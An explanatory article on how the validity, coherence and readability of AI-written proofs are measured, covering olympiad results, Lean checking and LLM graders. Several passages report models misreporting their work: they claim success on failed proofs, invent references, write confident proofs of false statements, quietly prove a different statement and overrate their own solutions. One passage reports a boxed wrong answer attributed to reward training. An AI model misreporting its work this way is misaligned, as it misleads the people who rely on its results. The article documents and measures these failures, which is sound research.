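# Explanation quality in machine-generated proofs: validity, coherence and comprehensibility

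## What makes a proof valid, coherent and comprehensible

A mathematical proof is an argument that conclusively establishes a statement from assumptions that mathematicians already accept. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, now write proofs for school competitions and open research questions. Even when the statement being proved is true, a step in the proof may not follow, the text may contradict itself, or human readers may be unable to work out why the result holds. Researchers have therefore begun to measure the quality of these proofs separately from the truth of what they prove.

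### Conclusion and derivation

A proof's conclusion is the statement it is meant to establish, and its derivation is the chain of steps the writer offers to support that statement.

About a century ago, David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a formal proof, or derivation, which Nesterov (2026) restates in *Can AI truly prove anything?*. It is a finite sequence of formal statements ending in the theorem, where each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Hardly anyone writes mathematics this way, and Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form. Hales explains in *Formal Proof* that ordinary proofs omit routine steps and assume a great deal of background because mathematicians write them for other mathematicians to understand. He cites a calculation that the number 1, defined in full in the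 foundational system of Bourbaki, a collective of mostly French mathematicians, takes over 4 trillion symbols. Mathematicians use a looser standard in practice. *Accepted proofs* (2023) quotes the mathematician Nathanson, for whom each line of a proof is "a simple consequence" of earlier lines or of theorems already proved.

Final-answer grading checks only whether the stated result is right and ignores the derivation. Suppose an examiner asks for the largest whole number that divides n³ − n for every integer n. The answer is 6. At n = 2 the expression equals 6, so no larger number can work, but a proof must also show that 6 always divides it. Final-answer grading gives full credit to everyone who writes "6", including those who guessed. Its appeal is practical. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that FrontierMath, an expert-level benchmark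 (a standard set of test problems), uses short numeric or symbolic answers because a computer can mark them.

Marking only the final answer can hide wrong reasoning. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a 2024 study, ProcessBench, in which the share of correct answers with invalid derivations reached 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. That rate is out of date, since the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but the problem with the method remains. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that marking outcomes alone cannot separate a system that reliably builds correct steps from one that exploits shortcuts. Whether a right answer with a bad derivation should count as a failure is disputed.

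### Three criteria

A derivation is *valid* when every step follows from the assumptions, from earlier steps or from established results, with no essential step missing. Hales gives Euclid's first proposition as an example of a missing step. Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle from two circles, each passing through the other's centre, and assumes without proof that the circles meet. They do meet, but Euclid's axioms don't guarantee it, so the derivation is missing a step even though its conclusion is true.

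*Coherence* is a property of the text as a whole. In a coherent proof, symbols keep their meaning, claims do not contradict one another, and each step has a clear place in the argument. Lee and Hockenmaier use the word more narrowly, calling a step coherent if earlier steps supply its preconditions. By this definition, "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step explains where the 42 came from. They separate coherence from validity, although much of the literature combines the two, and warn that coherence is more subjective to judge. Two research teams that annotated the same data disagreed over whether a trivially true step was necessary.

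*Comprehensibility* can be judged only for a specified kind of reader. A proof is comprehensible to such a reader if they can follow it, check it and explain why it works, with reasonable effort. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a study of LLM-written proofs, also treats proof quality as dependent on reader and context.

### One theorem, four derivations

All three criteria can be seen at work on a single small theorem: for every integer n, n³ − n is divisible by 6. The teaching notes in NRICH's *Common Divisor* suggest that students start by computing a few values and seeing what they notice. A student who stopped there might write this:

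> For n = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 the values of n³ − n are 0, 0, 6, 24, 60, 120. All of these are multiples of 6. The pattern continues, so n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every integer n.

The arithmetic is correct, the prose is clear and the conclusion is true, but the derivation is invalid because checking six cases does not prove a claim about infinitely many integers. The same reasoning can just as easily lead to a false conclusion. At n = 3, 4 and 5, the values of n³ − n are all multiples of 12, which suggests that 12 divides n³ − n for every n ≥ 3. At n = 6, however, the value is 210, which is not a multiple of 12.

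The next attempt has a good idea in it and a badly muddled text:

> We use induction on n. Factor n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1). One of the three factors is even, so n = 2k. One of them is a multiple of 3, so n = 3k. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides n. This completes the induction.

The proof mentions induction twice but never uses it. Induction proves a claim for a starting number and then shows that if the claim holds for any number, it holds for the next. The proof also changes the meaning of its symbols: n is the original integer in one sentence and the whole product in the next, and k is first half of that product and then a third of it. Taken literally, this gives 2k = 3k, so k must be 0 and the argument covers only n = 0. A patient reader can repair the proof by writing N for n³ − n, setting N = 2k and N = 3m, and deleting both mentions of induction. Every inference then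 holds, so the intended argument is sound even though the text is incoherent.

A third writer works by brute force:

> Dividing n by 6 gives n = 6q + r, where the remainder r is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Expanding the cube gives n³ − n = 6(36q³ + 18q²r + 3qr² − q) + (r³ − r). So n³ − n is a multiple of 6 whenever r³ − r is. For the six possible remainders, r³ − r equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. Therefore 6 always divides n³ − n.

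The six numbers are the ones the student computed. One line of algebra makes the invalid derivation valid by showing that six cases represent all the others. Girardi's university handout *Class Example using DA for Cases* uses the same method with three remainders to show that 3 divides n³ − n. The text is coherent, and anyone with school algebra can check it. But a reader who has checked every line still can't say much about why the number is 6, because the multiples seem to appear by chance.

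In *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, Lange (2016) takes the digits 1 to 9 on a calculator keypad and forms six-digit numbers by reading any row, column or main diagonal forwards and then backwards, as in 123321. All sixteen such numbers are divisible by 37. Checking them one at a time proves this but leaves it looking like a coincidence. Another proof uses the fact that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. Every such number then equals 1221(91a + 10d), which is divisible by 37 because 1221 = 3 × 11 × 37.

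For n³ − n the corresponding proof is short:

> n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is a product of three consecutive integers. Among any three consecutive integers at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, 6 divides the product.

This derivation is valid and coherent, and a reader who has followed it can explain where the 6 comes from. The same reader could probably also work out why 24 divides any product of four consecutive integers, which the table of remainders doesn't help with.

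Lange discusses nearly this theorem, and compares the proof above with one by induction that starts from 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. In Lange's view, the inductive proof falls just short of explaining the result because it handles the first triple separately from all the others. Lange is clear that a proof without explanatory power is just as valid as one with it. Other philosophers defend inductive proofs as explanatory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* describes a field with no agreed account of what makes a proof explain. Some theories base explanation on objective dependence among mathematical facts, while others tie it to a body of knowledge or beliefs. Comprehensibility is a more modest notion that concerns what a given reader can do with a proof, and one can test it without first settling what mathematical explanation is.

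How comprehensible even the best of the four proofs is depends on the reader. A pupil who cannot factor n³ − n will not get past the first line. A number theorist would need only one line: by Fermat's little theorem, n³ and n leave the same remainder on division by 2 and by 3. That proof is also valid, but the pupil could not follow it.

### Where the criteria meet

The three criteria are distinct but depend on one another. For example, a severely incoherent proof cannot be judged valid or invalid. The muddled induction proof was repairable because a reader could guess what each symbol was supposed to mean. If n had taken on a third and a fourth meaning, with nothing to indicate which was intended, there would have been no definite claim to check at each step.

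Milder slips can damage validity directly. According to *Proof, Validation, and Trains of Thought* (Selden and Selden, 2000), mathematicians do much more than read a proof when they check it. For example, if a passage sets out to prove something about every number x and opens with "Let x be a number", the checker makes sure that x has not already appeared. Reusing x is poor style, and it can also make the proof invalid. If x already has some special property from an earlier paragraph, the argument covers only the numbers with that property.

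Gaps are harder to classify. Lee and Hockenmaier hold that when a writer leaves out an intermediate step, the next step becomes incoherent but stays valid, because one could still deduce it from what came before. This is reasonable when the omitted step is routine, but less convincing when it is the hard part of the problem. Someone has to decide which case applies to a written proof, so a verdict on validity also depends partly on what the expected reader can fill in.

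An invalid proof can feel clear. The student's derivation is the easiest of the four above to read, but it contains no reason why the theorem is true. A reader who accepts it has therefore not understood why the theorem is true, but may feel the same as one who has. In an exploratory study, *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden had eight undergraduates, majoring in mathematics or mathematics teaching, judge four student-written arguments for one theorem. The students tended to focus on surface features, and their ability to tell whether an argument was a proof was very limited. The sample was small, but the theorem, which Weber (2008) gives as "If 3 divides n², then 3 divides n", was hardly advanced.

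Machine-written mathematics makes this worse because the prose is so good. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes its main failure as text that is fluent, plausible and wrong, with outright incoherence a lesser problem. The paper cites a 2025 test in which researchers gave models deliberately false theorems. The strongest model tested still produced a confident "proof" about 29% of the time. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* traces the problem to single assertions. One false claim in the middle of a proof can make the whole argument unsound without any visible sign of the error, even when every later step is locally correct.

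### Graders, judges and readers

Experts traditionally assess proofs by reading them. When they have many proofs to mark, they usually use a marking scheme, or rubric, which lists what earns or loses marks on a given problem. A scheme out of seven for n³ − n might give two marks for the factorization, two for the even factor, two for the multiple of 3 and one for combining them. The checked cases would earn nothing. The proof by remainders is valid, but it would also earn nothing unless the scheme listed it as an alternative. A good scheme therefore needs to include alternatives, and the grader needs the judgment to credit valid proofs it omits. However, detailed schemes make the marks easier to audit. One format in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* (2026) requires, for each deduction, the name of the criterion, the marks awarded out of the maximum, the specific error and the reason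 it matches the deduction.

Expert time is scarce, so researchers increasingly use LLM judges, which are large language models asked to grade or compare texts. Lee and Hockenmaier note that a judge can be asked to assess a whole derivation, find the first wrong step, or assess a single step given the steps before it. A judge can also score several qualities separately. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) prompts its judge to rate faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality, each from 1 to 5. Separate scores still depend on how well the judge reads the proof, though, and LLM judges are prone to the same error as the eight undergraduates. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its judge tended to give too much credit to solutions with polished frameworks and technical vocabulary, without checking the conditions those frameworks depended on.

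Researchers measure comprehensibility directly by giving a proof to its intended readers and testing whether they can, for example, explain a step, find a gap or apply the idea to a new problem. Neither kind of grader does this. An expert who calls a proof clear is predicting how well other people will understand it.

### What Lean and its kernel check

A proof assistant is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof written in such a language is a formal proof, which Hales defines as one that contains every logical step, down to the fundamental axioms, and does not rely on intuition. Hales considers a formal proof less intuitive than an ordinary one but less prone to logical error.

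Lean is the proof assistant that OpenAI and Anthropic have used for their machine-checked mathematics. In it, the theorem about n³ − n looks like this:

```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n ^ 3 - n
```

So far this only states that 6 divides n³ − n for every n in ℤ, the integers, and the proof comes after it. An author usually writes the proof with tactics, which are commands that, for example, split a problem into cases or simplify an expression. Each tactic generates a proof term, a fully detailed object in Lean's underlying logic, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects that term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. With this design, only the kernel has to be trusted. Tactics can be elaborate and full of bugs, but a bad one cannot make a correct kernel accept a false theorem.

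An author can leave part of a Lean proof unfinished with the keyword `sorry`, which tells Lean to assume the missing part. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends running a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list for a finished proof should contain at most three standard axioms, and a `sorry` in the proof or in any result it uses adds another.

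The kernel can have bugs, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents proved very good at finding them in 2026. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues responded by shipping four additional kernels with it, so that users can run the same proof through several independent checkers. One of the four has a machine-checked proof of its consistency. Breitner, who supervised the AI system that built that kernel, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug without being told to. An undetected logical error is now unlikely in a proof that passes all the checkers.

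A larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Lean checks the proof of the statement, but a human reader has to check its meaning. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and no proof can exist. Trying to prove the statement would reveal that mistake. A statement that is too weak is harder to catch because it can still be proved. If ℕ replaced ℤ in the theorem above, Lean would accept a proof that leaves out every negative integer.

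The kernel also doesn't check how readable a proof is. It accepts both the table of remainders and the argument from consecutive integers, and it would accept a version a thousand times longer.

The kernel's approval also does not extend to a written proof that accompanies the code. In autoformalization, an AI system translates written mathematics into a formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that the translation can compile even when the original argument is wrong, because the system can change the argument as it translates. For example, given the student's six checked cases and the Lean statement, an AI system could supply the missing algebra, or drop the cases and factor the expression. The kernel would accept the result, but the student's proof would still be invalid.

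## Olympiad problems: right answers and failed proofs

In mathematical olympiads, contestants, usually school pupils, write full proofs for experts to mark. Many of the problems also have a short final answer, so researchers can compare how often an AI system finds the answer with how often it proves that answer correct. In 2025 the two rates could differ widely.

### A case missing from a Putnam proof

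Graders of the Putnam Competition, a famously hard contest for undergraduates, give most of the marks for the proof, even when a problem has a short answer. After the 2024 contest, someone posted online that OpenAI's o1-pro had earned a very high score, but he had marked the solutions himself and misunderstood how the Putnam works. A Putnam grader would probably have given them a low score.

The first problem that year shows how this can happen. It asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The answer is n = 1, where a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 works. To rule out larger n, a proof can divide out any common factor of a, b and c, then try to reach a contradiction by showing that all three are even. Since 3bⁿ must be even, b is even. If n is at least 2, bⁿ is a multiple of 4, so a is even. If n is at least 3, aⁿ and bⁿ are both multiples of 8, so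 c is even.

The last step fails for n = 2, because a² and b² need only be multiples of 4. That case needs its own argument, using remainders on division by 3. OpenAI's o3-mini overlooked this and used the same step for every n from 2 upwards, so its derivation was invalid even though its answer was right. When asked to mark this solution in a fresh conversation, o3-mini gave it full marks all four times.

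### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade AI-written proofs for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They began within hours of the problems' release, so the first models they tested could not have seen the solutions in training. They eventually tested 11 models, with four attempts at each problem, for a total of 264 solutions.

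The four graders had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem from 0 to 7. The USAMO does not publish marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions on a forum for competition mathematics. Problem 1, for example, concerns the digits of a large power. A contestant earned one mark for finding a formula for each digit, three for rewriting the formula in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for finishing the argument.

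The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. Those three earned most of their marks on the two easiest problems. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. All of these models are now obsolete, but their failures are still instructive.

Problem 5 asks for which k a certain expression is always an integer, and the answer is all even k. QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, earned no marks in four attempts. In one of them it stated the correct answer but then put "2" in a box as its final answer, with the explanation that the problem required a boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards models for a boxed answer that a computer can check. A grader who checked only the final answer would also have marked this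 attempt wrong, but because of the boxed "2" rather than the proof.

The graders also recorded the first error in each failed solution. Faulty logic was the most common kind, ahead of unproven assumptions, hopeless strategies and mistakes in algebra. Models, especially o3-mini, often dismissed crucial steps as trivial. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented references when it was stuck, and all four of its attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the graders could not find. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models claimed success every time except in two attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

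Clearly written solutions were not necessarily valid. According to Petrov and colleagues, o3-mini and o1-pro generally wrote clear, logically organized solutions but averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. Google's Flash-Thinking wrote far less clearly. In one attempt at Problem 6, which asks for a proof, it began several strategies, abandoned each of them and ended with "The final answer is Yes".

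### How one proof failed

Flash-Thinking's attempt at Problem 2 was much tidier. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. It assumes that, for some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

The model argued by contradiction, starting sensibly by supposing that all the roots of P were real. It then chose the roots to be 1, 2, …, n and looked at the divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k). Because these roots are all positive, the divisor's coefficients are nonzero and alternate in sign. That contradicts the problem's condition on P, so the model concluded that P must have a nonreal root.

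The calculation is correct, but the model replaced the problem's P with a polynomial of its own choosing. With other real roots, the result can depend on which factors are chosen. If P is (x − 1)(x + 1)(x − 2) and k is 2, the first two factors give x² − 1, which has no x term, while the last two give x² − x − 2, which has no zero coefficient. A proof has to show that every possible set of real roots allows a choice of k factors whose product has no zero coefficient.

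One way to do this is by counting. Leaving out one root at a time from any k + 1 of the roots gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. Suppose each has a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients are never zero, so only k − 1 positions remain, and two of the divisors must have a zero in the same position. These two share k − 1 factors. Comparing them shows that the product of the shared factors has two adjacent zero coefficients, which is impossible when all the roots are real and nonzero.

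Flash-Thinking's solution contains none of this, and its four attempts at Problem 2 scored zero. It used more advanced notation but made the same mistake as the student who checked six values of n³ − n.

### The Open Proof Corpus

Six problems are too few to measure how often a right answer comes with an invalid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Over four weeks, 13 graders with olympiad experience marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason.

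A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least 5 out of 7. The graders forgave small calculation errors and missing cases that were easy to fill in. They failed a proof if it called a step trivial when it wasn't, extended a pattern without proving it, or relied on a theorem that nobody could quickly find online. The prompt had told the models not to skip steps, so the graders assumed that a model which skipped one could not prove it. "Incorrect" therefore includes proofs with gaps as well as proofs with false statements.

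Two graders marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error.

To measure the gap, the team took 112 problems with short answers, kept only solutions whose final answer was right, and had the graders read the derivations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When the team also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%. A correct proof accompanied 59.5% of o3's answers. Invalid proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

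The corpus also confirmed that models rarely admitted failure. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stated that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from 2004 in more than 15 solutions, often for questions that had nothing to do with geometry, and always at a point where it seemed to be stuck.

The team also used the marked proofs to test LLM judges. On 292 of the proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% with a majority of five votes, which is about as often as two human graders agree. GPT-4.1 agreed only 61.4% of the time. Marking every proof incorrect would have given 64% agreement. The better judges were less reliable on unfamiliar material. On 560 solutions to undergraduate problems, GPT-5's agreement fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

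Even so, this was a large improvement on *Proof or Bluff?*, where o3-mini scored its own solutions at 19.5 out of 42 and human graders scored them at 0.9. Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the improvement to newer models, clearer prompts and the easier task of judging proofs as correct or incorrect. Three of the four models they tested for self-evaluation were still less accurate at judging their own proofs than at judging other models' proofs.

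### Gold medals and perfect scores

Scores rose quickly after that. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school pupils, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both systems wrote complete proofs in ordinary mathematical prose for five of the six problems.

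A DeepSeek model scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) arranged the evaluation with the contest's organizers and describe it in *Beyond Benchmarks*. The official graders marked the AI solutions by the same schemes as the human ones. The graders knew that an AI had written these solutions, but not which one.

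In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's IMO. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, sent its model's solutions to the IMO organizers for marking, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help during the test. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores. The investor Deedy Das reported that four other AI systems, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 42 out of 42 in an unofficial test.

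Human graders and model judges can still mark the same proof differently, as NVIDIA's entry shows. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, built a system that writes hundreds of candidate proofs for a problem, has models judge each one 16 times, and uses their criticism to revise the best candidates. Official IMO graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, with full marks on four problems and one mark each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit to the same two failed proofs. The error was only about two points, but because both sets of judges made it, Moshkov and colleagues suspect a shared blind spot, which adding more model judges might not fix.

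Another approach is to test the proof with calculations. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches small cases for counterexamples to a proof's claims and checks its algebra with software. On the 2026 IMO problems, every model with room to improve scored higher in this system than in its own developer's coding tool. A counterexample shows that a step is false, but a proof that passes these checks may still be invalid.

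### How far the gap has closed

For the strongest models, the gap has almost disappeared on contest problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck and colleagues report results for seven models on the 2026 USAMO, which asks for proofs, alongside their average on several sets of final-answer problems:

| Model | Final-answer problems | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
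| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two columns come from different problems, and the team chose some of the final-answer problems for their difficulty. Unlike the Open Proof Corpus, the table therefore can't show how many right answers had invalid derivations. It does show that final answers were still a poor way to rank models in early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.4 on answers but 21 points behind it on proofs. Claude Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek-v4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on answers but lost to both on proofs.

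The best newer models are also much better at admitting failure than the models of 2025, which almost never did so. In a test called BrokenArXiv, the same team asks models to prove research-level statements that are false. GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses to the August 2026 edition and never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove it in the other 91.

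Other recent models are less dependable. The test gives a model full credit for identifying a statement as false, two thirds for admitting it can't prove the statement, one third for proving a different statement without saying so, and nothing for a false proof. A model that always gave up would score 66.7%. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, so it must often have given a false proof or changed the statement. None of the open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored above 66.7%.

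Valid proofs also differ in how easy they are to read, which olympiad marks do not measure. The human judges of the 2026 USAMO solutions consistently found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow and praised their use of sections, claims and lemmas. Gemini 3.1 Pro explained more intermediate steps. Qwen3.5's solutions were often too short and left out important details, while GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to parse. Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments are somewhat subjective, and they did not test whether other readers would agree.

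Solutions to the two geometry problems were so hard to read that they affected the marking. Many models used pages of algebra instead of geometric reasoning, as did every successful solution to the 2025 USAMO's geometry problem. A jury of three LLMs marked all the 2026 solutions first, and the team then reviewed them by hand. For geometry, however, the reviewers assumed that the jury had found every error and mainly checked that it had penalized the same error equally in different solutions, so they probably missed any mistake that all three LLMs had missed.

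## ProofGrader and QEDBench: language models as graders of proofs

Marking proofs by hand is slow. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking more than 1,300 university-level proofs. LLM judges are far cheaper. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid between about 0.2 and 16 cents per proof, depending on the model. Several teams have now measured how closely LLM judges' marks match those of experts.

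### From prompt to mark

An LLM judge receives a prompt containing at least the problem, the proof and instructions. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reproduces one that tells the model to look for logical errors, incorrect steps and unclear reasoning. The model must reply with a whole-number mark from 0 to 7, an assessment that justifies the mark, and a list of specific errors, which is empty if the mark is 7.

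Researchers can give the judge a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. In one prompt, *QED-Nano* (2026) instructs the judge to follow the scheme but to put the validity of the reasoning first. The judge should also allow for different techniques and a different order of steps, so a valid proof need not resemble the reference solution.

Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, for example, is about polynomials with a nonreal root. One marking scheme gives one mark for reducing the problem to k + 1 roots, two for showing that two of the divisors have a zero coefficient in the same position, two for deducing two adjacent zeros, and two for proving that adjacent zeros are impossible when all the roots are real. A proof that stops after the second stage gets at most 3. Specific examples alone earn nothing, so Flash-Thinking's attempt should score zero, but the judge has to notice that it covers only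 a single example.

The written justification may not be the reason for the mark. In QEDBench, the judges first returned only a number, then explained it in response to a second prompt that included that number.

### What a judge needs besides the proof

The scheme for Problem 2 comes from ProofBench, a dataset introduced in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* to compare designs for LLM judges. It contains 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote a solution to every problem, and five experts marked the 435 solutions on a scale from 0 to 7.

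Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. A common weakness in the early drafts was giving partial credit for merely stating a lemma. The experts used the final schemes as a guide and also gave credit for valid solutions that took a different approach from the scheme's.

The team then had six models mark the same solutions with different information in the prompt. The table gives the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark for five of them, in points out of 7:

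| Judge | Proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge, and much more than the reference solution did. With a scheme, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than o3 was without one. Adding the reference solution to the scheme improved only o3's marks.

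Much of the improvement came from stricter marking of bad proofs. With neither aid, o3's marks were 0.92 points too high on average, and 1.7 points too high for proofs that deserved 0 to 2. With both aids, its average bias almost disappeared, and it gave good proofs higher marks than before. A judge without a marking scheme has trouble telling how much of the problem a failed proof has solved.

Some of the agreement may come from the judge and the experts using the same marking scheme. When the team gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its marks were further from the experts' marks, even when the new scheme came from the same model and prompt. A low error on ProofBench therefore partly reflects a shared way of assigning marks to each step, and another group of experts might assign them differently.

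The benefit of a marking scheme also depends on the task. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) found that providing a reference proof or marking scheme did not significantly improve judgments of whether proofs were correct. A scheme may matter less for this task because the judge doesn't have to divide seven points among the parts of an incomplete proof.

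The best design, called ProofGrader, gives o3 both aids, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Taking the median lowers the average error slightly, from 0.98 for a typical single run to 0.93, and makes the marks vary less from run to run.

The team inspected 50 of the solutions on which the marks from ProofGrader's runs differed most from the experts' marks. ProofGrader's marks were too high about as often as too low. When a mark was too high, ProofGrader had often treated a fatal error, such as a reduction to a simpler case that didn't work, as a minor gap in the explanation. When a mark was too low, it had counted one flaw twice, required a justification for a tiny step or penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

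### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

A judge can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. To test this, the team had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Human experts marked all 464 proofs. Each automatic judge then picked one proof per problem, and the team averaged the human marks for that judge's picks.

ProofGrader's choices averaged 4.14 out of 7. A version of o3 that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. Always taking the proof with the highest human mark gives 4.62, which no judge can beat because the same human marks decide the score. The team reports that ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the yes/no judge and human choice:

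> (4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) = 1.66 / 2.14 ≈ 0.78

The percentage depends on the baseline, and a yes/no judge is a weak baseline because it cannot rank the proofs it accepts or choose the least bad of those it rejects. Measured from a stronger baseline, the same 4.14 would close a smaller share of the gap. The test also rewards choosing the best available proof, even if it is flawed, and an average of 4.14 means that many of the chosen proofs still had serious faults.

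ProofGrader marks only mathematical correctness and leaves readability, clarity and elegance for future work, so a valid proof that is nearly impossible to read can earn a 7. These marks would not help a developer who is choosing training examples pick the clearer of two valid proofs.

### How closely human graders agree

All these tests compare the models' marks with human marks, but human graders also disagree with each other. In ProofBench, 41% of the solutions had more than one expert grader, and those experts' marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. ProofGrader was within one point of the experts' mark 77.7% of the time. Pass/fail decisions leave less room for disagreement, and graders agreed on about 90% of those in the Open Proof Corpus.

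*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs* examined disagreement more closely, using correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO that were altered to include errors meant to cost a particular number of marks. Two experts marked 48 of the altered solutions. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point in 85%, with an average difference of 0.62 points. The experts agreed with each other better than any of the 20 models agreed with them, by a measure that corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more.

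The same researchers reduced ProofGrader's error by 14% with a different procedure. A model first argues for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair those marks are for the proof, returning more often to the ones that look most promising. This keeps the model from committing to its first impression.

A grader's experience can affect marks too. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied an undergraduate course in which teaching assistants give separate marks for a proof's solution and its writing. A graduate assistant, an undergraduate assistant and an LLM grader independently marked 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. In the LLM grader, two copies of o3-mini each proposed a mark, and a third copy chose between the two marks.

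The table shows how often each pair selected the same item from the marking scheme:

| Pair of graders | Solution quality | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate and undergraduate | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Graduate and LLM | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| Undergraduate and LLM | 62.7% | 78.7% |

The two kinds of assistant agreed with each other much more than either did with the model, despite their different levels of training. Their disagreements often arose because one had missed an error. These percentages are not corrected for chance, and graders can have high agreement simply because most students deserve the same mark. The higher figures for writing therefore don't prove that writing is easier to judge.

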